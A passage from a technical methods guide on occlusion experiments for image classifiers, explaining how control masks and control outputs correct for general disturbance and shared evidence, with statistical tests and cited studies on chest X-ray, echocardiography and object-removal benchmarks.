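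The second mask can't correct for evidence that the control outputs lose under the first one, so ē remains in the formula. The pavement rectangle may also cover something that the dog output uses, such as the dog's shadow, which would make the crossed contrast too low.

The control mask may also disturb the classifier less, because a grey rectangle changes grey pavement much less than it changes a brown dog. One precaution is to choose a position where the rectangle changes the pixel values about as much as it does over the dog.

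### Scaling by relative sensitivity

If the two masks disturb the classifier very differently, the experimenter can estimate a ratio of sensitivities instead. This takes many control masks in different harmless places. Suppose that across these masks the dog logit drops by 0.5 on average and the control logits by 0.4. The dog output is then 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 times as sensitive as the controls, and the scaled contrast is

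2.4 − 1.25 × 0.5 = 1.775

Shi and colleagues derive this correction for epidemiology. Here, the ratio comes from control masks. Bots and colleagues describe a more general version, the double-negative-control approach, which uses a negative control exposure and a negative control outcome. It requires a function that converts the bias in the control outcome into the bias in the outcome of interest. In this example, that function is multiplication by 1.25.

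If 1.775 is the true target-specific effect, the crossed contrast of 1.8 is 0.025 too high. Using either the control outputs alone or the control mask alone gives 1.9, which would be 0.125 too high.

The two versions disagree more when the masks differ more in how much they lower the controls. If the controls had dropped by 1.2 under the target mask, the crossed contrast would be 1.1 and the scaled contrast 0.9. The crossed contrast assumes that the general effect on the dog output exceeds the general effect on the controls by the same 0.1 under both masks. The scaled contrast assumes that this gap grows in proportion to the disturbance, which seems more natural, since a mask that causes no disturbance should cause no gap. But it also assumes that one ratio holds for every position and every kind of disturbance, including any that is peculiar to masking the dog.

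The ratio should come from the average drops, because ratios at single positions can be extreme. Suppose the dog logit drops by 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 at three positions, and the control average drops by 0.6, 0.55 and 0.05. The ratio of the averages is 1.25, but the average of the three ratios is 3.3, almost entirely because the control average barely dropped at the last position.

Even a careful estimate of the ratio may be wrong, so a range is safer than a single number. *Identifiability and partial identification under spatial confounding in additive risk models* (2026) tests this in simulations from spatial statistics, using intervals that should contain the true effect 90% of the time. When the assumed scale of the negative control was moderately wrong, the intervals from plain subtraction contained the true effect noticeably less often than that, but those from a method that allowed a range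 of scales did not. Under a severe violation of another assumption, plain subtraction failed badly, while the range method often returned an empty interval, a sign that the control and the outcome were incompatible. For the street photograph, a ratio between 1.0 and 1.5 gives a target-specific effect between 1.65 and 1.9.

### A control mask on chest radiographs

Published masking experiments often use a control mask without control outputs. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether pneumonia is present. For 452 cases in which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding, they counted how many correct answers changed when they blacked out the box.

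They also blacked out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, either in the corner farthest from the box or in an anatomically matched place. The matched place was the box's mirror image in the other half of the chest for 322 boxes and a shifted position for 119. The remaining 11 boxes were too large for either of these positions, so they put the mask in the corner, where it overlapped the box.

The table gives the share of correct answers that changed, for the three vision-language models that used the image and for a classifier built on the image model RAD-DINO:

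| System | Box | Matched place | Corner | Box minus matched place, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 5.6% | 18.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 3.0% | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 9.8% | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 3.5 |

(Gemma's difference is not exactly 20.2 because it includes only cases that the model answered under every mask involved.)

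The control mask matters most for Qwen. Masking the box changed 17.5% of its correct answers, but masking the matched place changed 13.5%, so general disturbance from masking could account for most of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.3 to 8.0 percentage points.

However, the matched mask may have hidden evidence too. Edema, for example, often affects both lungs, so a mirrored mask can cover the other half of the finding. The three vision-language models kept 73% to 88% of their correct answers about edema with the corner mask, but only 42% to 67% with the matched mask. The corner, by contrast, often contains little anatomy, so a mask there may disturb a model less than one over the lungs. If so, the two placements give rough lower and upper bounds on the effect of hiding the evidence, 4.0 to 7.7 points for Qwen and 18.2 to 27.9 for MedGemma.

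A small difference doesn't show that a system ignores the finding. Some findings had several boxes, and the mask covered only one of them. One radiologist judged that 58 of 120 sampled boxes covered the finding's main location, and another judged that 47 did. When two radiologists read masked X-rays, covering the box changed 38% of one reader's correct answers and 13% of the other's, so they could often answer from the rest of the image.

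Control outputs could have helped to explain the changes under the mirrored mask. Suppose an X-ray shows edema and also a pacemaker outside both masks. If the mirrored mask changed the answer about edema but not the one about the pacemaker, hidden evidence would be the more likely explanation. If it changed both answers, the more likely explanation would be that masking disturbed the model's answers in general. The RAD-DINO classifier has a separate output for each finding, so these scores would have taken almost no extra work to collect. The vision-language models would have needed an extra question for each masked image.

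Lotfinia and colleagues also recorded the probability of "yes" for seven of the eight systems they tested, which would make it possible to compare drops in log-odds. This could matter a lot for Gemma, whose average confidence was 99.7% on the answers that stayed correct after masking.

### A control mask on ultrasound videos

Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, used a less conspicuous fill. Their models use an ultrasound video of the heart to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat. Han and Kim divided the image into a 7-by-7 grid and replaced the cells over the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the image. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of cells outside the ventricle.

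Replacing the ventricle changed the estimate of R(2+1)D, a convolutional network, 6.0 times as much as replacing the control cells did. The ratio was 2.0 for VideoMAE, a transformer, and 3.4 for R(2+1)D on videos of children's hearts.

The result depended on masking the ventricle throughout the clip. An expert had traced the ventricle in only two of the 32 frames, and when Han and Kim masked just those two, VideoMAE's ratio fell to 0.95. That ratio alone would have suggested that the model didn't use the ventricle, but the ventricle was still visible in the other 30 frames.

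Because the fill was random, Han and Kim checked whether the measurement was repeatable. For each video they ran two independent batches, A and B, of three random fills, with new control cells each time. They then calculated

reliability = Cov(A, B) / Var((A + B) / 2)

Reliability, the share of the variation between videos that reflects lasting differences rather than chance, was between 0.90 and 0.98. High reliability rules out random noise as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that the control mask was fair, because a mismatch between the masks would recur in every batch.

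The control cells probably didn't fully match the ventricle. Han and Kim drew the cells independently, so they could be scattered, while the ventricle is one connected region. On ImageNet photographs, scattered patches disturbed a classifier more than a single blob did. If the same holds here, the ratios are too low. But the inside of the ventricle is usually darker than the tissue that supplied the fill, so the replacement may have changed the ventricle more than the control cells, which would make the ratios too high.

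These models have only one output, so there was no other output to use as a control. A model that also estimated the size of the right atrium, another chamber of the heart, could show whether replacing the left ventricle disturbed its estimates in general. This would help most with VideoMAE, because a modest mismatch between the masks could explain much of a ratio of 2.0. The two outputs would have different units, so the comparison would need the scaled version. The experimenter would also have to check that the atrium output doesn't rely on the left ventricle.

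### Testing the difference itself

With many photographs, the experimenter can calculate a crossed contrast for each one and test whether the average differs from zero. A common mistake is to test the target and the controls separately, find that only the target's drop is significant, and conclude that the target dropped further.

Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, looked for this mistake in 513 articles from five leading journals. In 157 of them, the researchers compared two effects in a way that could lead to the mistake. Of these, 78 tested the difference correctly and 79 contained the mistake at least once. Among another 120 articles, on cellular and molecular neuroscience, none used the correct test and at least 25 contained the mistake. The conclusions were not necessarily wrong. In about a third of the cases in the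 main sample, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the missing test would have been significant.

Suppose that over 100 photographs the dog output drops by 0.50 on average and the bicycle output by 0.30, each with a standard error of 0.20. The dog output's drop is significant (p = 0.01) and the bicycle output's is not (p = 0.14). The difference is 0.20, and its standard error depends on how closely the two drops move together from one photograph to the next:

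| Correlation between the drops | Standard error of the difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The separate tests are the same in every row. Error bars on the two averages wouldn't help either, because they don't account for the correlation between the measurements. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues recommend plotting the difference with its own error bar when the measurements come from the same subjects. In a masking experiment, the subjects are the photographs.

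Subtracting a control can also add noise. If the target's drop has standard deviation σt across photographs, the average control drop has σc, and their correlation is ρ, then

variance of the output contrast = σt² + σc² − 2ρσtσc

This is smaller than σt², the variance of the raw drop, only if

ρ > σc / (2σt)

If the target's drops have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the control's have one of 0.6, subtracting the control's drops reduces the variance only when the correlation between the two exceeds 0.3. At a correlation of 0.7, the variance falls from 1.00 to 0.52, but at 0.2 it rises to 1.12. If the control's standard deviation is more than twice the target's, no correlation is high enough. The subtraction may be worthwhile even when it increases the variance, because it is meant to remove bias, and averaging over more photographs reduces only the noise.

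The crossed contrast involves a second subtraction, which adds noise. If every drop has independent noise with variance σ², the crossed contrast with K control outputs has variance 2σ²(1 + 1/K), twice that of the output contrast. Averaging over several control masks in each photograph reduces the variance that the control mask adds.

### Resampling whole inputs

One hundred photographs with five control outputs each give 500 control drops, but drops from the same photograph are not independent. If a photograph is unusually easy to disturb, all five of its drops will tend to be large. With a correlation of 0.6 between drops from the same photograph, the 500 drops estimate the average about as precisely as 147 independent ones would.

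Treating such measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of a neuroscience journal and suspected it in another 36%.

A bootstrap avoids the problem if it resamples whole photographs. The experimenter draws 100 photographs at random, with replacement, keeping each one's outputs and masks together. They calculate the sample's average crossed contrast and repeat the process, say, 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. For the scaled contrast, they should also re-estimate the ratio of sensitivities in each round, or the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the ratio.

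Sometimes the right unit to resample is larger than a single input. The 452 chest X-ray cases came from only 321 patients, so Lotfinia and colleagues resampled patients rather than cases. For frames from a street video, the unit should be the video.

### Ranking the target among the controls

A single photograph can't be resampled this way, but the experimenter can rank the target's drop among the drops of its control outputs. With C controls, the p-value is

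p = (1 + number of controls that drop at least as far as the target) / (C + 1)

With C controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(C + 1), however far the target drops. In the street photograph, the dog logit drops further than both controls, but p is still 1/3. A p-value of 0.05 requires 19 controls and 0.01 requires 99, but few photographs contain that many suitable objects.

The test requires the outputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their drops is equally likely if the mask removed no evidence for the target. The drops can be correlated, as long as the target's drop is no more strongly correlated with the controls' drops than those are with one another. An output twice as sensitive as the others would break exchangeability because it would tend to rank first under any mask. Picking the target because it scored highest also breaks exchangeability, since its score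 is the most likely to fall back.

To make the outputs more comparable, the experimenter can divide each output's drop by its average drop under the control masks and rank the results. The ratio is unreliable for outputs that hardly respond to the control masks, because dividing by a number near zero magnifies noise.

With many photographs, the experimenter can count how often the target ranks first. If there are five exchangeable controls in each of 100 independent photographs, the target should rank first about 17 times by chance, and the probability of 30 or more is about 0.0007. However, if the dog output is more sensitive than its controls in every photograph, it could rank first 30 times even if the masks removed no evidence of a dog.

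Identifying which individual photographs show an effect is harder. Testing 100 photographs at an overall level of 0.05 with the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.0005 or less for each, which takes at least 1,999 controls per photograph. *Compound p-values for competition-based testing* (Lee, Barber and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways around this. One is to pool the controls from all the tests, which allows much smaller p-values but is valid only if the controls are comparable across tests. In the paper's stomach tumour example, the tissue varies so much from place to place that pooling would make the p-values badly wrong. Controls from a photograph of a quiet street may likewise be a poor guide to a photograph of a crowded one.

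Their own method first compares the outputs within each test. In a masking experiment, it would keep only the output with the largest drop for each photograph, then compare each target it kept only with the controls it kept for other photographs. The resulting p-values are valid in aggregate but not necessarily individually. The Bonferroni correction still works with them, but the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a popular method for limiting the share of false discoveries, may let through more of them than intended.

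### Empirical calibration

When there are dozens of negative controls, the experimenter can fit a curve to them instead of ranking them. This method, mentioned earlier, is called empirical calibration. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) developed it for research on drug safety in *Interpreting observational studies*.

The method assumes that the biases of the controls follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and estimates both from the controls, allowing for the random error in each one. For a new estimate y with standard error s, it then calculates

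z = (y − μ) / √(τ² + s²)

and converts z to a p-value in the usual way.

Schuemie and colleagues tried this on three study designs, using drugs not believed to cause the outcome as controls. About 5% of the controls should have been significant at the 0.05 level. Before calibration, 17 of 34 usable controls were significant in one design, and 33 of 46 in each of the other two. After calibration, the numbers fell to 2, 5 and 3.

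For example, the antidepressant sertraline was associated with bleeding in the upper digestive tract, with an odds ratio of 2.2 and p < 0.001. The average bias in that study design corresponded to an odds ratio of about 2.5, so bias alone could explain the result, and the calibrated p-value was 0.71. The link between isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, and liver injury remained significant after calibration, at p = 0.01.

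Those negative controls were exposures, but the method also works with negative control outcomes, which correspond to a classifier's control outputs. For example, *Evaluation of disability in patients exposed to fluoroquinolones* used 45 medical conditions that the drugs were not believed to cause.

Suppose the street-photograph classifier has 40 suitable control outputs, each with a drop averaged over many photographs, and the fitted values are μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.4. A dog drop of 2.4 with a standard error of 0.2 gives z = 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.00002. Another target output with a drop of 1.2 and the same standard error gives z = 1.6 and p = 0.12, even though its drop is six standard errors above zero.

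More photographs wouldn't make this second result significant. They would shrink s towards zero but leave τ unchanged, so z could never exceed (1.2 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 1.75. This limit makes sense because more photographs can't show whether the output lost evidence or is just more sensitive than most.

Empirical calibration can give p-values below 1/(C + 1), but only because it assumes the shape of the distribution. None of the 40 controls would normally lie near 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, so a p-value of 0.00002 depends on the normal curve being accurate where there are no data. The rank test would give 1/41, or about 0.024, if the dog output dropped the most.

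The controls must also be subject to the biases that could affect the target. Schuemie and colleagues give the last digit of a person's zip code as an example of a bad control for nutrition research, because it would show no bias. In a masking experiment, labels that are absent from the photographs would be similarly bad controls. They would pull μ towards zero and make ordinary disturbance look like lost evidence.

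*Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2021) reports simulations with an unmeasured confounder, in which ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 31% of the time. Calibration with five negative controls raised this to 91% when the confounder affected the controls with random strengths, but only to 36% when it didn't affect them. Thirty controls did only slightly better than five. In the 91% case, calibration also made the intervals about five times as wide.

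These simulations calibrated the intervals with both negative controls and artificial positive controls, which have a known effect. Calibration usually worked less well with negative controls alone, so the figures may be too optimistic for a masking experiment that has only control outputs.

Shared evidence can make some of the controls invalid, and with 40 outputs it is hard to check every one. Schuemie and colleagues expect a few invalid controls to make little difference. In *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, Zhang (2025) works on making the calibration robust when only some of the negative control outcomes are valid.

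### What to report

Readers need enough detail to tell whether a contrast comes from the target or from the controls. In the review of 184 papers that Bots and colleagues cite, 43.5% didn't even specify the type of bias they were trying to address. A report on a masking experiment should include:

- the kind of disturbance that the controls are meant to capture, and the reasons for expecting them to capture it
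- the fill, and the size, shape and position of both masks, including how much of the evidence the target mask covers (for a video, in how many frames)
- the starting score and the drop of every output under each mask, including controls that the analysis left out
- the output contrast and the crossed contrast, and the scaled contrast with a range of plausible ratios if there are enough control masks
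- a confidence interval for the difference itself, with the unit of resampling and the number of units
- the number of control outputs, if the analysis uses ranks or calibration, and the uncalibrated result beside the calibrated one
- the reliability across repeated draws, if the fill or the control position is random

For the street photograph alone, the experimenter could report the contrasts but not a confidence interval for photographs in general.

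## When the target and control outputs share evidence

The calculation so far leaves out the leash output because the grey rectangle covers one end of the leash. If the experimenter uses it as a control anyway and the leash logit drops by 1.7, the dog output's contrast is 2.4 − 1.7 = 0.7, compared with 1.9 when the bicycle and bench are the controls. The dog output lost the same evidence in both cases, but the contrast is smaller because the leash output lost evidence too.

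The most serious failure of an output contrast occurs when the target and control outputs share evidence. Averaging over more photographs or adding a control mask does not reduce the error.

### How much the contrast changes

Let e_t be the evidence that the target output loses and e_c the evidence that the control output loses, both in logits. Their ratio is

s = e_c / e_t

(This s has no subscript. The sensitivities s_t and s_c are separate quantities.) If the two outputs are equally sensitive and there is no noise, the general effect cancels, leaving

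output contrast = e_t − e_c = (1 − s) × e_t

In the street photograph, the general effect was 0.5. The dog output lost evidence worth 1.9, and the leash output lost evidence worth 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2. So s is 1.2 / 1.9 = 0.63, and the contrast is (1 − 0.63) × 1.9 = 0.7.

The table shows the contrast for other values of s, with the same general effect and the same loss of evidence for "dog":

| Control output | s | Control's drop | Contrast |
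|---|---|---|---|
| Gains evidence | −0.2 | 0.12 | 2.28 |
| Loses no evidence | 0 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| Leash | 0.63 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Loses as much as the dog output | 1 | 2.40 | 0.00 |
| Loses more than the dog output | 1.2 | 2.78 | −0.38 |

Using the leash alongside better controls reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With the bicycle, bench and leash as controls, the average control drop is 0.9 and the contrast is 1.5. Using the median drop of 0.6 instead gives a contrast of 1.8.

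When s is between 0 and 1, the contrast is too small but keeps the right sign. A clearly positive contrast is therefore still evidence that the target output lost evidence, even if the experimenter suspects some sharing. Negative values of s are more dangerous because they exaggerate the effect and can make one appear when there is none. For example, if the mask hides no evidence for the target but hides evidence against the control label, the control logit rises relative to the target logit and the contrast is positive.

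### How outputs come to share evidence

The simplest cause is a region that contains evidence for both labels. The grey rectangle hides the collar end of the leash, which is direct evidence of a leash. Outlines or boxes usually show this overlap, and a tighter mask can reduce it but reveals more of the dog's outline.

Outputs for an object and its parts can also share evidence, though less obviously. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) edits photographs to remove one essential part of an object. Vision-language models often report that the part is still visible, and they seem to infer it from the rest of the object. A classifier's "wheel" output could likewise depend on the whole bicycle. It would then be a poor control when the frame is masked, even if both wheels are visible.

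One object can also be context for another. If the classifier has learned that leashes usually come with dogs, hiding the dog will lower the leash logit even if the whole leash stays visible.

Nested labels are an extreme case. If the classifier had an "animal" output and the photograph contained no animal besides the dog, s could be close to 1. If there were pigeons beside the dog, masking the dog might barely lower the animal logit, so s can vary between photographs for the same pair of labels.

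Finally, the masked content may have counted against the control label. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* gives an example from a segmentation model, which assigns a label to every pixel. When the researchers removed the plant from a pot, the model often relabelled the pot as a trash can. The plant had apparently been evidence against "trash can", so masking it would probably raise a classifier's trash-can output. Using that output as a control would make the plant's contrast too large.

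Several of these causes can act together. The leash output may have lost both the pixels of the collar end and the context the dog provided, and the value of 0.63 doesn't show how much each contributed.

### When the contrast is near zero

Suppose the dog logit and one control logit both drop by 2.4, so the contrast is zero. There are at least two possible explanations. The mask may have removed no evidence and disturbed both outputs by 2.4, or it may have disturbed both by 0.5 and removed evidence that contributed 1.9 to each. Both explanations predict the same drops, so the experimenter needs another measurement to tell them apart.

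When masking the dog lowers the control logit by about 2.4, unrelated outputs can help show whether the control lost evidence or the mask disturbed the classifier generally. If the bicycle and bench logits also drop by about 2.4, general disturbance is the better explanation. If they drop by only about 0.5, the control probably relies on evidence from the dog. The experimenter can also place a similar mask on the pavement. An output that loses 2.4 under the dog mask but only 0.4 under the pavement mask has probably lost evidence under the dog mask. Without either measurement, the experimenter should report that the test was inconclusive, not that the dog made no difference.

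Sometimes the experimenter wants to know how much more the target score falls than the score for a related label. Suppose a bird classifier gives high scores to two similar species, and the experimenter masks the beak. Both scores may fall because a beak is evidence for both species. The difference between the two drops measures how much the beak favours one species over the other. If the outputs are about equally sensitive, the shared part of the drops should cancel, and a difference near zero means that the beak did little to separate the two species.

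What the contrast estimates therefore depends on the control. With an unrelated control, it estimates how much evidence for the target label the mask removed, while a closely related control gives an estimate of how much of that evidence was specific to the target. In the street photograph, 1.9 is the estimate of all the evidence removed for "dog", and 0.7 is the estimate of the part specific to "dog" compared with "leash". Dividing 0.7 by 1 − s to recover 1.9 makes sense only when the goal is to estimate all the evidence removed.

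### Removing objects from photographs

The best direct evidence that outputs rely on the same parts of an image comes from experiments that remove one object and measure the scores for others. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, an early example from 2018, used a second network to fill the holes with plausible background. It removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because larger holes were hard to fill.

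In one photograph, the classifier's keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed but only 1.99 with the monitors removed and the keyboard left in place. The monitors were evidently stronger evidence of a keyboard than the keyboard itself. The computer-mouse output was the most extreme case. In more than 90% of photographs with a mouse, removing some other object left a lower mouse score than removing the mouse did.

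Yet the mouse output was among the more accurate, with an average precision of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. An output can detect its label very well by relying on neighbouring objects, as long as the test photographs contain the same neighbours. Choosing control outputs that are about as accurate as the target therefore does nothing to prevent them from sharing evidence with it.

The segmentation model showed similar links. Removing a car noticeably changed the model's outline of the road in 21% of pictures and of the sidewalk in 22%. The effect also appeared in unedited photographs, where the overlap between the predicted and true road was 0.86 with cars and 0.68 without. For sidewalks, it was 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without. Streets without cars may differ in other ways, but the fill cannot explain this gap.

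To check whether the fill caused the segmentation changes in edited pictures, the researchers measured how removing each kind of object affected each class that the model segments. A few pairs showed large effects and most showed little. They concluded that the fill was not the cause, since a fill artefact would have affected the segmentation after every removal. This is the same reasoning as with control outputs, applied to every pair of removed object and class. The check can detect a large general disturbance better than a small one, because the researchers counted only changes above a threshold.

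Training on edited pictures reduced the dependence, but like other kinds of retraining, it produced a different classifier. The share of mouse photographs that failed the test fell from 95% to under 36%, and the share of keyboard photographs fell from 58% to 28%.

The classifier in that study was built on VGG-19, an old convolutional network, so the study's percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the method is still used. In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) removed objects from 500 COCO photographs to make 1,727 edited versions, then asked vision-language models whether particular objects were present. People retouched many of the edited pictures by hand, because a leftover shadow or a cat's tail can reveal the removed object.

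One of their measures, InDecision, is close to a control output. It is the percentage of questions about other objects whose answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after the edit. Moon and colleagues interpret such changes as a sign that the model answers at random without using the picture. The changes could also come from a general disturbance caused by the edit, or from shared evidence, since a model that depends on the monitor to recognize the keyboard would change its answer about the keyboard when the monitor is removed. Separating these explanations would require recording which object each edit removed and which answers changed, not only the overall percentage.

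Other recent tests partly make this separation. *ContextShift* (2026) scores object detectors on the manipulated object alone as well as on every labelled object in the picture, because including the unmodified objects would dilute the direct effect. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes one object from each picture and checks whether the model still detects it from context. If it does, the target output has evidence outside the mask, and the experimenter would underestimate how much the output relies on that kind of object, even with a perfect control.

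Outputs for small objects seem to depend most on the surroundings. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, image models shown objects without their surroundings kept an average of about 20% of their performance on the smallest third of objects and about 80% on the largest third. Masking one dog is much less drastic, but the result is a reason to prefer large objects as controls. It is also a second reason to rank the bicycle above the bench in the street photograph.

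### Lipstick and gender

Whether two outputs share evidence depends on the training data as well as the labels. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) studied this in *FaceX*, with classifiers that predict a person's gender or age from a photograph of the face. They used Grad-CAM instead of masking. Grad-CAM makes a heatmap of the regions that contribute to a score, and they averaged the heatmaps over 19 regions and accessories, such as the lips, hair and earrings.

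The lips ranked first of the 19 for a gender classifier trained on CelebA, a large collection of face photographs in which lipstick is strongly associated with women. They ranked 13th for one trained on FairFace, a collection balanced by gender and race. If a classifier trained on CelebA had outputs for both "female" and "wearing lipstick", masking the mouth would probably remove evidence for both. The lipstick output would therefore be a poor control for gender in that classifier, but it might be a better one in a classifier trained on FairFace.

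The heatmaps show which regions matter but not which features within them, so the lips could have ranked first partly because of their shape. To address this, Sarridis and colleagues examine the most influential image patches and train classifiers on data with a known shortcut. In one such dataset, 99% of the women and 1% of the men wore lipstick, and the lips again ranked first for gender.

Other shortcuts gave less predictable results. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men wore earrings, the earrings ranked only fifth, while the lips were among the top regions. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that women with earrings often wore lipstick too, and that lipstick was easier to learn. When two attributes both matched the label 99% of the time, the classifier often relied mainly on one. The higher-ranked of the two regions had an average rank of 1.25, and the other 6.67.

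Outputs whose labels often occur together in the training data could share evidence, but co-occurrence doesn't show whether they do. Excluding every strongly linked label will remove some good controls, and it may also miss outputs that share evidence with the target through a third feature that nobody counted. Decorrelated probes, which are extra outputs trained to overlap less, may reduce some of the remaining sharing, but any control output still needs to be checked on the classifier itself.

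### Every mask against every output

The most informative check is to mask each labelled object in turn and record the drop of every output. This takes one run per mask, and each run gives all the outputs at once. Here are invented results for the street photograph, using grey rectangles of the same size:

| Masked place | Dog output | Bicycle output | Bench output | Leash output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
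| Dog | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Middle of the leash | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Bicycle | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bench | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Empty pavement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If all the numbers in a row were high, that row's mask would probably be unusually disruptive, and if all the numbers in a column were high, that column's output would probably be unusually sensitive. A single high number where the mask covers one object and the output is for another suggests that the two outputs share evidence. Here the leash output drops by 1.7 under the dog mask but by only 0.4 or 0.5 under the masks on the bicycle, bench and pavement.

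These numbers also give a rough estimate of s. Under the three unrelated masks, the dog logit drops by 0.47 on average and the leash logit by 0.43. Under the dog mask, they drop by 1.93 and 1.27 more than that. Dividing the leash logit's extra drop by the dog logit's gives 0.66, close to the 0.63 calculated from the bicycle and bench outputs.

Outputs need not share evidence symmetrically. If the leash is the target and the dog output is the control, the same calculation with the leash mask gives 0.63 / 1.57 = 0.40. The estimates assume that the dog and leash masks each cause about as much general disturbance as the other three masks, and the bicycle and bench columns support that assumption here.

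Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) published a matrix of this kind in *What You See is What You Classify*, but their masks keep a region and hide everything else. Their classifier was a VGG-16 with 20 classes, and they trained a second network to draw a mask for each class around the part of a photograph that matters for classification. They then applied the masks for five classes to test photographs of each of those classes and recorded the softmax probability of the class in the photograph.

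| Class in the photograph | No mask | Bottle region kept | Car region kept | Cat region kept | Dog region kept | Person region kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 20.6% | 15.3% | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| Car | 70.5% | 6.7% | 62.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| Cat | 72.8% | 6.1% | 6.2% | 60.6% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| Dog | 58.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5.9% | 57.6% | 4.6% |
| Person | 69.4% | 8.9% | 6.2% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 71.0% |

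Keeping the correct region preserved most of a class's probability, and keeping any other region reduced it to near 5%, the probability of each class if all 20 were equally likely. Among the incorrect regions, the dog's probability was slightly higher with the cat region than with the bottle, car or person region, and the person's was highest with the bottle region, perhaps because people often hold bottles.

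The low numbers are a weaker sign than they seem that the outputs use separate evidence. Most photographs of dogs contain no cat, so the cat mask would usually keep very little of the picture, and almost any output would fall. A matrix for choosing controls should use photographs that contain both objects.

A high number away from the diagonal can also mean that a mask is too loose, even if the two outputs use different evidence. In the same table for Grad-CAM's masks, the dog's probability was 8.2% instead of 5.9% when the cat region was kept, and the cat's was 9.0% instead of 6.3% when the dog region was kept. The photographs and classifier were the same, so the increases must come from the masks. With masks from an adapted version of another method, Real-Time Image Saliency, the dog's probability was 57.6% when the cat region was kept and 61.2% when the dog region was kept.

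A mask that keeps only one region shows whether that region's evidence is sufficient, while an ordinary mask, which removes the region, shows whether the classifier needs it when everything else is visible. If a dog's head and body are each enough for the classifier, keeping either one preserves the score, and removing either one barely lowers it. The two kinds of matrix can therefore differ without either being wrong.

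Stalder and colleagues also found evidence outside the objects. In a photograph of a train, their method and the others they tested all marked the tracks as important, and most training photographs of trains show tracks. Two outputs could share such a background even if their objects never overlap, so the list of masks should include prominent background regions as well as objects.

### Graded controls and a range of results

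Many photographs don't contain enough labelled objects for a useful matrix. The experimenter can instead rank the control outputs in advance from unrelated to closely related, using label definitions and co-occurrence in the training data. Suppose the street-photograph classifier also had outputs for "person" and "animal":

| Control output | Drop under the dog mask | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | 0.4 | 2.0 |
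| Bicycle | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Person | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Leash | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Animal | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Shared evidence predicts larger drops for labels more closely related to the target, as in the table. General disturbance alone would produce this pattern only if the related outputs also happened to be more sensitive. A control mask on the pavement can test this, because if "leash" and "animal" were more sensitive, they would drop further than "bench" under that mask too.

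The drops in the outputs for unrelated labels give the best estimate of masking's general effect. If the drops level off at about 0.5 as the labels become less related to the target, 0.5 is a reasonable estimate. If the drops keep shrinking, even the least related output may share some evidence with the target, and the general effect may be smaller than any of the drops.

Since nobody knows s exactly, the experimenter should also report results for a range of plausible values. Let r be the target's sensitivity divided by the control's, D_t the target's drop and D_c the control's. The additive model then gives

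e_t = (D_t − r × D_c) / (1 − r × s)

With s = 0, this is the scaled contrast. With the bicycle and bench as controls, D_t is 2.4 and D_c is 0.5:

| | s = −0.1 | s = 0 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1.73 | 1.90 | 2.38 |
| r = 1.25 | 1.58 | 1.78 | 2.37 |
| r = 1.5 | 1.43 | 1.65 | 2.36 |

The target-specific effect is between 1.43 and 2.38 in every case, so the conclusion that the dog output lost a lot of evidence doesn't depend on the exact values.

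The leash gives a much wider range. With equal sensitivity and s between 0.4 and 0.8, the estimate runs from 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17 to 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. The upper end is larger than the dog logit's entire drop of 2.4, so it would require the general disturbance to have raised the dog logit. If the experimenter rules that out, the effect cannot exceed 2.4 and s cannot exceed 0.71. The correction doesn't work for a control closely related to the target, because as s approaches 1, the formula divides by a number near zero and even a small error in s makes the result useless.

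### Double dissociation

In the matrix for the street photograph, masking the dog lowers the dog output much more than the bicycle output, and masking the bicycle does the reverse. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, call this pattern a double dissociation.

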